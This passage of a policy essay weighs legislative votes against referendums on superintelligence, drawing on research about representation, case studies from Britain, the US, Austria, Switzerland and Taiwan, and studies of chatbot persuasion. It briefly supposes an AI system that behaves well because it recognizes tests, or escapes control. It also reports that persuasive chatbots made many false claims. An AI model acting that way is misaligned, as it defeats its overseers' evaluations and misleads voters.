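The middle column may be the best guide to votes on superintelligence for now, because neither party has a settled position on it and a legislator's record on taxes or abortion is little help in predicting her vote. If so, an increase in support from 40% to 60% in her district would raise the chance of a yes vote by 23 percentage points. However, she may have strong personal views about AI that would not be reflected in an ideology score based on other issues.

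The study covered only laws that citizens had challenged, so legislators probably represent the public better on ordinary laws. Legislators voted with their districts 80% of the time on laws that the public later upheld, and 49% of the time on laws that it repealed. The referendum campaigns may also have changed some people's minds after the legislature voted. According to an interview in the Niskanen Center's *How voters judge Congress*, about 65% of US House votes on prominent issues agreed with district opinion, which is close to the figure for the states.

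### What an unpopular vote costs

In *Out of Step, Out of Office* (2002), Brandice Canes-Wrone, David Brady and John Cogan tested whether voters punish House members for their voting records. They studied elections from 1956 to 1996, allowing for each district's politics, the quality of the challenger and campaign spending. Members won fewer votes, even in safe seats, if they voted with their party more often than their district's politics would suggest. Moving from the middle of the party to its extreme lowered an incumbent's vote share by one to three percentage points.

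This measure covers a member's whole record, so it can't show the electoral effect of a single vote. It may also be out of date, because later researchers reported that the electoral penalty for extremism fell abruptly in 1994. Canes-Wrone and Kistner (2022) re-examined that claim in *Out of Step and Still in Congress?*, allowing for the possibility that voters judge incumbents and challengers differently.

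In *Members of Parliament are Minimally Accountable for Their Issue Stances*, Hanretty, Mellon and English (2021) examined how MPs' positions on Brexit affected their support in Britain's 2017 general election, a year after the country voted to leave the European Union. Newspapers and the BBC had published most MPs' positions, both main parties had members on each side, and voters named Brexit as the most important issue. Even so, a voter who disagreed with her MP about Brexit was only three percentage points less likely to vote for that MP.

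For an MP, the effect is smaller still. Suppose 60% of her constituents oppose superintelligence, and each constituent is three percentage points less likely to vote for her if she disagrees with them. Siding with the 60% instead of the other 40% would then raise her vote share by only (0.6 − 0.4) × 3 = 0.6 points. The penalty for disagreement over Brexit was about one and a half times larger where the main challenger took the other side, but few seats are close enough for even that to matter. Hanretty and colleagues asked MPs to estimate the effect, and the MPs' estimates were about right.

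Some votes lose legislators far more support. Hanretty and colleagues cite an American finding that Democrats who voted for President Obama's health care law lost about eight percentage points of the vote in 2010. Brooks Hays, an Arkansas congressman, lost his seat to a write-in candidate in 1958 after voters decided that he was too moderate on school desegregation. Almost half of those who voted nationally that year had read or heard nothing about either candidate for Congress, but Miller and Stokes found that everyone they interviewed in Hays's district knew of both.

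A member who votes against public opinion on superintelligence can't know whether she will lose few votes over it, like British MPs in 2017, or lose her seat, like Hays. AI's low priority among voters suggests she would lose few votes, though heavy advertising could change that before the next election.

Voters seem to have more influence when they choose a representative than when they threaten to remove one. Matsusaka found that legislators in close districts were no more likely than others to follow their constituents, and that being barred from running again made little difference. *Long-Term Consequences of Election Results* (Fowler and Hall, 2015) likewise found that officials don't adapt their votes to their districts over time. The result of a close election can therefore affect how a district is represented for a decade or more. On this evidence, Jane Mansbridge's selection model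 describes legislators better than her sanctions model.

### Abolishing the death penalty

Britain's Parliament abolished hanging for murder while most of the public wanted to keep it. On 21 December 1964, the House of Commons voted 355 to 170 to approve the principle of a bill by Sydney Silverman, a Labour MP. It was a free vote, in which parties don't tell their members how to vote. The bill passed its final Commons vote by 200 to 98 in July 1965 and became law that November. Polls in the mid-1960s generally found that around two-thirds or more of people supported capital punishment.

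Supporters of abolition argued that hanging didn't deter murderers and that courts made mistakes. In 1953, a royal commission had found no clear evidence that abolition elsewhere had led to more killings. Britain had hanged Timothy Evans in 1950 for a murder that his neighbor, John Christie, almost certainly committed. Opponents thought that the fear of hanging saved lives, particularly those of police officers, and that Parliament should not ignore the public on this question.

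In 1965, Parliament passed an act suspending hanging for five years. Hanging would return in July 1970 unless both Houses voted to keep the act. The Labour government held the vote early, on 16 December 1969, despite complaints that the full figures for the trial period were not yet available. The Commons voted 343 to 185 to make abolition permanent, and the Lords agreed two days later.

Voters hardly punished legislators for supporting the abolition of capital punishment. In the 1966 election, the uncle of a murdered child ran against Silverman as a supporter of hanging. He won more than 5,000 votes, an impressive result for an independent, but Silverman kept his seat. Hanretty and colleagues quote a study of that election which found no evidence that capital punishment had a significant effect. In 1970, voters who wanted hanging back would have struggled to find a party to support, because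 the leaders of all three main parties had voted for abolition.

A later Parliament could have restored the death penalty, and MPs voted many times on whether to do so. In 1983, the Commons rejected restoring it by 368 to 223, even though Margaret Thatcher, who favored hanging, had just won a landslide victory. MPs rejected it again in 1994 by 403 to 159. Public support for the death penalty fell slowly, from about 75% in the British Social Attitudes surveys of the mid-1980s to below half for the first time in 2014, almost 50 years after the first act.

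That change doesn't prove that MPs were right in 1965. People who have never lived with hanging may oppose it simply because they are used to a country without it. Recorded homicides roughly doubled in the three decades after abolition, but so much else changed that neither side could show whether hanging had deterred murder.

Defenders of trusteeship often cite this case, and it shows that legislators can defy the public on a serious moral question without losing its consent to be governed. But MPs chose the option that was easier to reverse. If abolition had been a mistake, Parliament could have restored hanging, though it could not have revived the victims of any murders that hanging would have deterred. If keeping hanging had been the mistake, there would have been no way to undo a wrongful execution. The closest parallel is a legislature that bans superintelligence while most voters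 want it built. A legislature that authorized superintelligence against the public's wishes would be overriding voters to take the less reversible option.

The five-year trial could also be a model for a ban. Unlike Alex Sobel's draft, a law that prohibited superintelligence until a fixed date would force legislators to review the evidence again. But a deadlocked legislature could let the ban lapse without deciding that superintelligence was safe.

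### The bank rescue of 2008

In September 2008, as large American financial firms were failing, the Bush administration asked Congress for $700 billion to buy bad mortgage assets. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and Federal Reserve Chairman Ben Bernanke warned of disaster if Congress refused. House leaders of both parties backed an amended bill, but members rejected it on 29 September by 228 votes to 205.

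Poll results depended on how the question was worded. In polls conducted over the same few days, the Pew Research Center asked about investing billions to keep financial markets secure, and 57% approved. The Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg asked whether the government should use taxpayers' money to bail out private companies, and 55% said no. Calls and emails to Congress, by contrast, ran heavily against the bill, and there were so many that the House's computer systems struggled to handle them.

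Members in close races were the most likely to vote no. The statistician Nate Silver counted 38 of them, of whom only eight supported the rescue, while the rest of the House split 197 to 198. Models of pandering predict this behavior when an election is near, and this one was five weeks away. Matsusaka found a different pattern in the states, perhaps because few state laws attract so much attention so close to an election.

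Some members voted no out of conviction rather than to please voters. Jeb Hensarling, a Texas Republican, feared that the plan would lead the country toward socialism, and some Democrats objected that it helped banks more than homeowners. Supporters had mixed motives too. The economists Atif Mian, Amir Sufi and Francesco Trebbi found in *The Political Economy of the US Mortgage Default Crisis* (2010) that members who received more campaign money from the financial industry were more likely to vote for the rescue.

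The Dow Jones index of share prices fell by about 7% on the day of the first vote. On 1 October the Senate voted 74 to 25 for a new version that raised the limit on insured bank deposits and added tax cuts. The House approved it two days later by 263 to 171, with 58 members switching from no to yes. John Lewis, a Georgia Democrat, said he switched because doing nothing would cost more than acting.

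It isn't clear whether the 58 members changed their votes because they had learned something, had won concessions or were getting different calls from constituents. All three happened in the same four days. A member who heard from constituents whose pensions were shrinking could have switched as either a trustee or a delegate.

Congress could reverse part of its decision, because the act released the money in stages and allowed Congress to block the last $350 billion. An attempt to do so failed in the Senate by 52 to 42 in January 2009. The government eventually recovered more from the banks than it had put into them, but in a Pew poll in early 2012, 52% of respondents still thought the rescue had been wrong, while 39% thought it had been right.

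Voters had trouble judging the result because they couldn't see what would have happened without a rescue. Share prices fell by another 18% in the week after the bill passed, and unemployment kept rising for a year. Many voters also didn't know which president to hold responsible. Pew found in July 2010 that only 34% of Americans knew the program had begun under President Bush, while 47% thought it had begun under President Obama. Utah Republicans refused to renominate Senator Bob Bennett that year partly because he had voted for the program.

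Legislators could face similar pressure in a vote to authorize superintelligence if a government warned that a rival was months from building it. They would have to rely on officials whose claims they had no time to check. The House got a quick response to its first decision in 2008, whereas a refusal to authorize superintelligence would not show whether the system was dangerous. Shares in AI companies might fall sharply after such a vote, but that would only show how much profit investors had expected.

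### The vote to begin leaving the European Union

In June 2016, 51.9% of British voters chose to leave the European Union. Hanretty and colleagues report that about 75% of MPs had campaigned to remain, and that around half of all MPs had taken the opposite side from their constituents. The referendum was not legally binding, and in January 2017 the Supreme Court ruled that ministers needed an act of Parliament to start the process of leaving.

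MPs approved the principle of the bill by 498 votes to 114 on 1 February and passed it a week later by 494 to 122. More than 300 of the 498 must have campaigned to remain, even if every MP who had not done so voted for the bill. Keir Starmer, then Labour's spokesman on Brexit, said he had wanted to stay in the EU but that his party was made up of democrats who had to honor the result. Labour and the Conservatives both instructed their MPs to vote for the bill, so party discipline may explain some of this deference to the public.

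Kenneth Clarke was the only Conservative MP to vote against the 2017 bill authorising the government to begin leaving the European Union. He cited Burke's speech at Bristol, but he could also have given a delegate's reason, since his constituency had voted to remain. Several Labour MPs gave that reason for opposing the bill. Tulip Siddiq, whose London constituents had voted heavily to remain, resigned from her party's front bench to oppose it.

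These MPs had to choose between a local majority and a national one. Chris Hanretty estimated that about 400 of the 650 constituencies had voted to leave. If every MP had voted as a local delegate, the House would have backed leaving by about 400 to 250, a much larger margin than the national vote of 52 to 48 percent. Similarly, if every district opposed superintelligence by 52 to 48 percent, a legislature of delegates would reject it unanimously, even though nearly half the public supported it.

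The bill also made leaving the default. Once the government gave formal notice on 29 March 2017, Britain would leave after two years, with or without agreed terms, unless it obtained more time or withdrew the notice. In March 2019 MPs voted on eight ways forward and rejected every one, the kind of deadlock Thomas Hartley had warned the First Congress about. The same could happen if a legislature voted to lift a ban on superintelligence from a future date, expecting to agree on safety rules in the meantime. If it failed to agree, superintelligence would become legal without any safety rules.

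Britain could have cancelled its withdrawal from the EU until it left on 31 January 2020. The EU's highest court had confirmed in December 2018 that a member state could revoke its notice to leave without the other members' consent. Now that it has left, Britain can return only if every member agrees.

In early 2017, YouGov found that slightly more people thought Britain had been right to vote to leave the EU than thought it had been wrong. By January 2025, 55% thought it had been wrong and 30% thought it had been right. MPs who obeyed the referendum acted as delegates of the 2016 voters, but not of the public living with the result years later.

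Elections gave voters little chance to judge that result. The 2017 and 2019 elections took place before Britain had left, and the next was in July 2024, more than seven years after the vote in Parliament. By then many of the MPs responsible had retired or lost their seats for other reasons, and the pandemic had made it hard to isolate the economic effects of leaving. Superintelligence could have much larger effects much sooner, but if a system took seven years to cause harm, voters would face the same problem.

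### Assisted dying

The British public has supported assisted dying for years, and MPs have voted both for and against it. In November 2024 YouGov found that 73% of people thought it should be legal in principle and 13% thought it should not. That month the Commons voted 330 to 275 for a bill by the Labour MP Kim Leadbeater to allow it for terminally ill adults in England and Wales. MPs approved the final text in June 2025 by 314 to 291.

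The bill then went to the House of Lords, where peers debated it until time ran out in April 2026, according to BriefTea's *MPs vote down assisted dying bill in surprise Commons defeat*. Unelected peers thus stopped a change that both the Commons and most of the public supported. Lauren Edwards, another Labour MP, introduced an almost identical bill on 17 June, as Bone (2026) reports in *Assisted dying bill defeated in House of Commons*. If the Commons had passed the same bill again, it could have become law under the Parliament Acts without the Lords' consent.

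On 11 September 2026, MPs rejected it by 286 to 270. By coincidence, that was also the date of the letter supporting Sobel's bill.

| Commons vote | For | Against | Total voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 November 2024 | 330 | 275 | 605 |
| 20 June 2025 | 314 | 291 | 605 |
| 11 September 2026 | 270 | 286 | 556 |

Votes in favor of the bill fell by 44 between 2025 and 2026, while votes against it fell by five. Some supporters had switched sides, and others presumably didn't vote. A bill can therefore fail without many MPs turning against it, and the public can't learn much about the views of MPs who don't vote.

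The government was neutral and the parties let their members vote freely. The Associated Press's *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying in England and Wales* (2026) describes some of their reasons. Janet Daby, who had supported the earlier bill, said that nightmares about death had made her realize she had never been comfortable supporting it. Zubir Ahmed, a surgeon, admitted that he was wrong as often as he was right when he had to predict whether a patient would die within six months. Other opponents feared that relatives would pressure vulnerable people. Edwards, however, thought the existing law was too cruel to remain in force.

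Andy Burnham abstained to avoid unduly influencing the debate, though BriefTea reports that he had wanted to delay the question until social care improved. A prime minister's abstention on superintelligence would be harder to defend, because his government runs the AI Security Institute and MPs would want to know what he had concluded from its work.

Ahmed's objection shows how a trustee can reject a popular bill without rejecting the public's values. Someone may want dying patients to have a choice and still think doctors can't identify those patients reliably enough. YouGov asked about the principle, so its poll couldn't show whether this bill's safeguards would work. Polls on whether companies should have to prove they can control superintelligence likewise can't show whether a particular bill's safeguards would work.

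Daby's reason is harder to reconcile with the trustee view. She may have learned from a nightmare what she really believed, but she gained no new evidence about the bill, and her constituents had no way to weigh the nightmare against their own feelings. If a legislator's judgment is only private unease, it is hard to see why it should count for more than her constituents' unease.

Parliament can return to the question, and Edwards expects it to. If Parliament legalised assisted dying, it could later repeal the law, but that would not help anyone who had died under it by mistake. It is too soon to know whether the bill's defeat will change public opinion. Zhu (2026) welcomed the result in *Assisted dying bill’s defeat is a victory for human dignity*, but most of the public disagrees with him.

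Voters and MPs can see how similar laws work in Belgium, Spain and Australia. No country could run a comparable trial of superintelligence for the others, because if a system built in one country escaped control, the countries that had waited to see the results would suffer too.

### How a superintelligence vote would differ

| Vote | Public opinion at the time | Could legislators reverse the decision? | Could voters judge the result? |
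|---|---|---|---|
| Abolish hanging | Mostly against | Yes | Poorly, because murder rates have many causes |
| Rescue the banks | Depended on the question | In part, by blocking the last of the money | Poorly, because they couldn't see the alternative |
| Begin leaving the EU | Narrowly for leaving | Yes, until January 2020 | Not at a general election until 2024 |
| Reject assisted dying | Mostly for legalizing it | Yes | Partly, by looking at other countries |
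| Authorize superintelligence | Mostly against, in current polls | Perhaps not | Only if elections continued |
| Ban superintelligence | Mostly for, though many prefer strict rules | Yes | Poorly, because they wouldn't see any disaster it prevented |

In all four cases, the legislature had more than one chance to decide. MPs suspended hanging before they abolished it, and the US House reversed itself within a week. Britain had almost three years to stop its departure from the EU, and MPs voted on assisted dying three times in less than two years. Members could follow or disregard the public knowing that they might be able to correct a mistake.

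A ban on superintelligence would give them the same opportunity, but an authorization might not. The fact that British democracy survived the abolition of hanging is therefore weak evidence that authorizing superintelligence against the public's wishes would be safe. The four cases are also famous, so they can't be used to estimate how often legislators who defy the public turn out to be right.

Legislators could try to get more than one chance to decide by granting permission in stages, as in the bank rescue. They might first allow a company to train a system in isolation, then require a second vote before anyone could use it and a third before it could operate without close supervision. Voters could learn more between votes, and an election might take place in that time.

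Staged permission would help only if the early stages revealed the danger and the system could not escape during them. A system that behaved well because it recognized the tests would pass each stage, leaving legislators overconfident at the last vote. Once a company had spent billions of dollars on the first stage, its investors and employees would also lobby for the second, and legislators who had supported the project might not want to admit they had been wrong.

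## Popular votes on contested technologies

Austria's parliament supported building a nuclear power plant, but voters refused to let it start after it was finished. Swiss and Taiwanese voters have also decided on contested technologies, sometimes against their legislators' advice.

### Zwentendorf

Construction of the nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, began in 1972 and cost about 5.2 billion schillings. In 1976 the government launched a campaign to teach citizens about the benefits and safety of nuclear power. The campaign started a public argument, and large demonstrations followed in 1977. The Social Democrats, who had a majority in parliament, passed a law in June 1978 to let the plant start operating, and Chancellor Bruno Kreisky put it to a referendum.

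On 5 November 1978, 50.47% of Austrian voters rejected opening the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, on a turnout of 64%. The margin was 30,068 votes, so the plant would have opened if about 15,000 people, fewer than one voter in 200, had changed sides. Some voters may have been voting on Chancellor Bruno Kreisky rather than the plant, because he had hinted that he would resign if he lost. He stayed in office, and his party increased its majority the following May.

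Parliament treated the close result as a broad instruction. Voters had rejected a law to start one plant, and within six weeks legislators had banned nuclear power throughout Austria. Some politicians tried to lift the ban, but their attempts faded after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. In 1997 parliament voted unanimously to keep the country free of nuclear power.

The Zwentendorf vote is evidence that voters can stop a project after investors have spent the money, which might be hard for legislators who had supported it for years. But a reactor that nobody has switched on is easy to leave off. If a company finished training a superintelligent system before the vote, someone could steal or copy it whatever the result.

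### Two Swiss votes on genetic engineering

Swiss citizens can propose a constitutional amendment by collecting 100,000 signatures. One such initiative, on the ballot in June 1998, would have banned research on genetically modified animals, patents on modified organisms and their release into the environment. The government, parliament, most Swiss scientists and the drug industry opposed it. Two-thirds of voters rejected it, on a turnout of 41%.

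In November 2005 the government and parliament opposed another initiative, for a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops, but this time voters approved it, with 55.7% in favour on a turnout of 42%. The moratorium still allowed scientific research, including field trials.

Voters rejected a permanent ban that threatened medical research and accepted a temporary one on crops that few farmers wanted to grow. The votes were seven years apart and concerned different uses of the technology, so the time limit alone can't explain the difference. Voters would find it harder to separate the uses of superintelligence, because the same system might both cure diseases and escape control.

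The time limit also mattered less than its supporters might have expected. In 2012, a national research program on the benefits and risks of modified plants reported finding no particular danger to health or the environment. Parliament extended the moratorium that year anyway, and it was still in force two decades after the vote. The two conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence might likewise be met many years apart.

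### Taiwan's threshold

Taiwan shut its last working reactor, at the Maanshan plant, in May 2025. The opposition parties that controlled the legislature wanted it running again, and they called a referendum for 23 August on whether the plant should continue operating if the authorities confirmed there were no safety concerns.

Of those who cast a valid vote, 74.2% voted yes, but the proposal failed. Taiwanese law requires yes votes to outnumber no votes and to exceed a quarter of all eligible voters. The proposal needed more than five million yes votes and got 4.34 million, on a turnout of 29.5%. With the same split of opinion, it would have passed on a turnout of about 34%. A proposal with only 51% support would also have passed on a 50% turnout.

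Despite the referendum's defeat, the economics ministry had by the end of November accepted the state power company's finding that restarting Maanshan was feasible.

| Question | Turnout | Result | What the legislature wanted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, 1978: start the Zwentendorf plant? | 64% | 50.5% no | Yes, by the governing party's votes | Parliament banned nuclear power |
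| Switzerland, 1998: restrict genetic engineering? | 41% | 66.7% no | No | Research continued, and parliament later passed a law on gene technology |
| Switzerland, 2005: a five-year moratorium on modified crops? | 42% | 55.7% yes | No | Parliament kept extending the moratorium |
| Taiwan, 2025: keep Maanshan running if it is safe? | 29.5% | 74.2% yes, but too few votes | Yes | The plant stayed shut while officials studied a restart |

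A threshold like Taiwan's in effect counts everyone who doesn't vote as supporting the existing law. A proposal to lift a ban on superintelligence could still fail with 74% of the vote, and so could a proposal to impose one, which would protect the companies. The risk of an irreversible mistake is a reason for a threshold only when the vote is on lifting a ban.

### Data centers on the ballot

Americans have recently voted on the data centers that house AI's computers. In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where a developer was planning a large data center campus, passed a measure by 2,710 votes to 1,371, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. It requires the city to get voters' approval before it creates a special tax district worth $10 million or more. Such districts are a common way to subsidize development. Katzenberger (2026), in *Wisconsin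 city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*, described the vote as the first of its kind.

On 3 November, communities in ten states voted on 41 measures on data centers, and opponents of the centers won all but one, as Trapnell (2026) reported in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, while Piqua, Urbana and three other Ohio communities banned all data centers. Voters in Janesville, Wisconsin, gave themselves a veto over any development costing more than $450 million on a former car factory site. Some measures, including several in Illinois, were only advisory.

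*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that, in all, 77% of voters opposed data center development. This figure is weak evidence of national opinion. More than half the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so many of the votes took place where opponents were already organized.

A vote on a data center is even weaker evidence of what voters think about superintelligence. Trapnell lists voters' worries as water, electricity, land and noise, and an organizer in Florida told Mahoney that people kept bringing up their utility bills. Someone could vote against a data center because of its cooling fans and still want superintelligence built elsewhere, or fear superintelligence and vote for the data center because of the property tax it would pay. Rejecting a data center in one town also does not stop the company from building it in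 another.

### The nearest thing to a vote on superintelligence

No jurisdiction appears to have put superintelligence to voters. The closest case is Bloomington, Indiana, where the city council voted 9–0 in June 2026 for a resolution, *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, that called for a moratorium on artificial general intelligence. On 4 November, with two members absent, the council voted 7–0 to ban the distribution and deployment of superintelligence within the city. The ordinance provided for civil penalties and let the city refer violations to the county prosecutor, according to WBIW's *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026).

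On 19 November, Bloomington Mayor Kerry Thomson vetoed an ordinance banning AI superintelligence. Askins (2026) reported in *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns* that she was worried about the city's research economy, its legal authority, and how it could enforce a ban without monitoring people's private digital activity. The council needed six of its nine members to override her, and its first chance was on 2 December. Dave Rollo, who sponsored the ordinance, hoped to agree on a version she would sign.

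Neither the council nor the mayor had to find out what residents thought, but the process gave both sides several chances to change the text. The council had already amended it to narrow its scope and to reassure people who use ordinary AI tools, and the veto gave Rollo a reason to revise it again. If the ordinance had gone straight to a popular vote, residents could only have accepted or rejected the original wording.

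### What voters know

Few voters in a referendum on superintelligence would read a safety report, but they may not need to if they can copy someone who has. In November 1988, Californians voted on five competing car insurance propositions, most of them long and technical. Insurers spent tens of millions of dollars on the campaign. Arthur Lupia surveyed 339 voters in Los Angeles County as they left the polls and reported the results in *Shortcuts versus Encyclopedias* (1994). Voters who knew little about the propositions except which ones the insurance industry supported voted much like well-informed voters. Those who knew neither the details nor the industry's position voted differently.

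*The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), by Lupia and Mathew McCubbins, argues that a shortcut like this works only if the voter believes that the person she follows knows more than she does. She must also believe that this person shares her interests or has some other reason to be honest, such as a penalty for lying. An opponent's endorsement can help too, as the insurers' did, because she can vote the other way.

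Endorsements on superintelligence would be harder to interpret than those of insurers, who nearly everyone knew wanted higher profits from the people voting. The heads of AI companies both warn of the danger and build the systems, and they disagree with one another about whether to stop. Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon signed the same statement, so a voter who trusts one and distrusts the other can't simply rely on who signed it.

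Later research gives more reason to doubt that shortcuts can fully replace political knowledge. Larry Bartels, in *Uninformed Votes* (1996), compared how Americans voted for president with how otherwise similar people would have voted if fully informed. The average gap for an individual was about ten percentage points. Incumbents did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, so the errors did not cancel out. Richard Lau and David Redlawsk ran mock elections for *Advantages and Disadvantages of Cognitive Heuristics* (2001) and found that shortcuts helped people who knew a lot about politics but made novices, who need them most, more likely to choose the wrong candidate.

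These two studies concerned candidates, whom voters have to judge on many things at once. Evidence from Switzerland, where people vote on policies several times a year, is more encouraging. Hanspeter Kriesi studied two decades of Swiss votes in *Direct Democratic Choice* (2005) and found that many voters relied on arguments about the proposal as well as on cues from parties. Matthias Benz and Alois Stutzer found in *Are Voters Better Informed When They Have a Larger Say in Politics?* (2004) that people with more rights to vote on policy knew more about politics. If having a vote gives people a reason to learn, a poll taken before a referendum on superintelligence has been called understates what voters would know by the end of the campaign. But the Swiss have had a lot of practice, and more than half of eligible voters there usually don't vote.

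Dentists and health officials advised American towns to add fluoride to their drinking water. Some towns left the decision to officials, while others put it to a popular vote. Robert Crain, Elihu Katz and Donald Rosenthal found in *The Politics of Community Conflict* (1969) that fluoridation was much more likely to go ahead when officials decided than when voters did. Towns held referendums where opposition was already strong, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, it suggests that a popular vote favors the status quo when a technology is unfamiliar and someone warns that it is dangerous. That tendency would make voters reluctant to lift a ban on superintelligence, and perhaps also to impose one that threatened tools they already used.

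### A question nobody can amend

A legislature can amend a bill before voting on it, but voters can only accept or reject a proposal as written. This gives power to whoever writes the proposal. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal worked out how much in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978).

Suppose the strictness of AI law runs from 0, for no rules, to 10, for a permanent ban on superintelligence. The middle voter wants a licensing system, at 5, and prefers whatever is closer to that. If current law is at 0, a campaign group can put a near-total ban, at 9, to a popular vote and win, because 9 is four steps from what she wants and 0 is five. If a legislator proposed the same ban, a colleague could move to amend it to 5, and a majority would support the amendment.

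The same method works in the other direction. If a permanent ban (10) is in force, an AI company can propose almost no regulation (1) and win for the same reason. But if current law is at 4, neither proposal can pass. The proposer's power therefore depends on how unhappy voters are with current law.

Voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey ranked their options in much the same way, so a referendum on Alex Sobel's bill could pass even if most of its supporters would have preferred a licensing bill that was not on the ballot.

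Legislatures can lose the advantage of being able to amend proposals when party leaders forbid amendments, and referendums can offer some of the same flexibility. The Swiss parliament may put a counterproposal on the ballot beside an initiative, and voters can approve both and mark which they prefer. Swiss initiatives also move slowly enough for parliament to respond. After campaigners submitted the initiative on genetic engineering in 1993, parliament had more than four years to debate it and prepare a milder law of its own.

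The wording of the question also matters, although a campaign can reduce its effect. In *When Does Ballot Language Influence Voter Choices?* (2015), Craig Burnett and Vladimir Kogan tested different descriptions of the same measures. The description changed how people said they would vote, but much less when they also saw endorsements and arguments from both sides. The same law on superintelligence could be put to voters as "Should companies be free to build AI that could cure cancer?" or "Should companies be free to build AI that nobody can control?"

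Officials can also read more into a referendum result than the ballot questions covered. In 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl, Italians voted on three questions about nuclear power: the government's power to choose sites, payments to towns that accepted a plant, and the state electricity company's share in projects abroad. None was about closing the existing plants, but the government closed them after voters went against the industry on all three.

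A small group may also decide what goes on the ballot. In Bloomington Township, Illinois, just over 200 voters came to a meeting in June 2026 to choose advisory questions for November, WMBD (2026) reported. The main question concerned a moratorium on large data centers. Another, on banning arms transfers to dictatorships, passed by 94 votes to 15.

Officials and courts can keep a question off the ballot. According to Ballotpedia, the council in Mason, Michigan, responded to a petition against its data center ordinance by repealing the ordinance instead of holding a vote. The mayor pointed out that the council could pass it again at the next meeting. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that voters had no right to a referendum on tax breaks for a data center.

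The date of a referendum can matter as much as its wording. In 2018 Taiwan held a referendum on the same day as local elections, and 5.9 million people voted to repeal a legal deadline for ending nuclear power. The next year, a new law moved referendums to August, away from elections. In 2021 voters narrowly rejected a proposal to move them back. The August 2025 referendum on the Maanshan nuclear plant then missed its threshold by about 660,000 votes. It might well have passed on an election day. Under such a threshold, a government that wanted to keep superintelligence illegal could make legalization less likely by scheduling the referendum away from elections.

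### Who answers for the result

A legislator who authorizes superintelligence has to put her name to the decision, can expect questions about it, and can be voted out if the result is a disaster. Voters who authorize it in a referendum don't face this accountability, because they mark their ballots in secret, owe nobody a reason, and can't be voted out.

Politicians who call a referendum and lose it sometimes lose office, as David Cameron did when he resigned after the Brexit vote, but Kreisky won the next election with a larger majority. Any such penalty is for losing the vote, whether or not the leader was wrong. A leader who won a referendum to authorize superintelligence could say for years afterward that the people had decided. Legislators have a reason to favor a referendum, because it lets them avoid a vote that might lose them their seats.

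Defenders of referendums reply that voters need no outside check because they have to live with the result. This argument holds for voters' own safety and income, but it is weaker for the interests of people abroad and people not yet born, who would share the danger without having a vote.

The difference between a referendum and a legislative vote is also smaller for superintelligence than for most issues, because voters may never get the chance to punish legislators for a disaster. A legislature then keeps little of its usual advantage except that its members must argue in public under their own names before they vote. Officials remain accountable for how they carry out a referendum. After the 2018 vote, Taiwan's government removed the deadline for ending nuclear power from the law but kept closing reactors, and voters could judge it for that.

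### AI in the campaign

AI could affect a vote on superintelligence. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), David Altman, a political scientist at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, argues that AI makes citizens' initiatives cheaper and more frequent. He has long regarded initiatives as a safety valve that lets citizens act when their representatives will not. Activists used to spend years drafting a law, gathering signatures and persuading voters, but AI can now do much of that work. Altman worries about losing that labor, because it forced campaigners to build organizations and gave the public time to think.

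Altman imagines a European country in 2029 where an AI system, funded by hidden backers, drafts a harsh immigration initiative, gathers the signatures in days and fills online forums with posts from invented citizens. The initiative passes with 58% of the vote. He proposes watermarks on AI-generated content, AI platforms run in the public interest and independent audits of algorithms.

The scenario is more persuasive than the history he cites to support it. He attributes recent electoral shocks to AI, including the 2016 Brexit vote, which took place years before anyone could cheaply generate convincing text or voices. His argument about cost is stronger because it doesn't depend on AI having decided any past election. It also applies to both sides, since ControlAI could use these tools to get a ban on the ballot and a company could use them to get one repealed.

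*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Hause Lin, Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and colleagues, 2025) measured how far voters moved after talking with a chatbot that argued for one candidate. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Donald Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposing voters were around ten points. Effects were also large on Massachusetts residents' support for a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Superintelligence is probably more like psychedelics, on which few voters can have had firm views, than like Trump, whom they had known for years.

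Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues tested what makes a chatbot persuasive in a larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 AI models. Training a model to persuade and instructing it to fill its answers with information worked better than tailoring arguments to the individual. The most persuasive combination moved opinion by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26 points among people who had disagreed at the start. About 40% of the effect of an ordinary conversation remained a month later. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, and nearly 30% of the claims in the most persuasive conversations were false.

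A shift on a 100-point scale is not the same as a change of vote, and the researchers paid people to have these conversations. Suppose 54% of voters oppose lifting a ban. A chatbot reaches a fifth of them and changes the minds of one in ten of those it reaches. That moves

0.54 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0108,

or about one percentage point of the electorate, and the ban survives with 52.9%. It would not survive if the vote were as close as Austria's. If the other side had a chatbot too, the effects would partly cancel out.

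Most of the cost of persuading voters comes from getting them to listen. Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 for each voter they persuaded, compared with about $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is too small to transform a campaign. Even so, at $74 each, changing the 15,000 votes that decided the Zwentendorf referendum would cost about $1.1 million.

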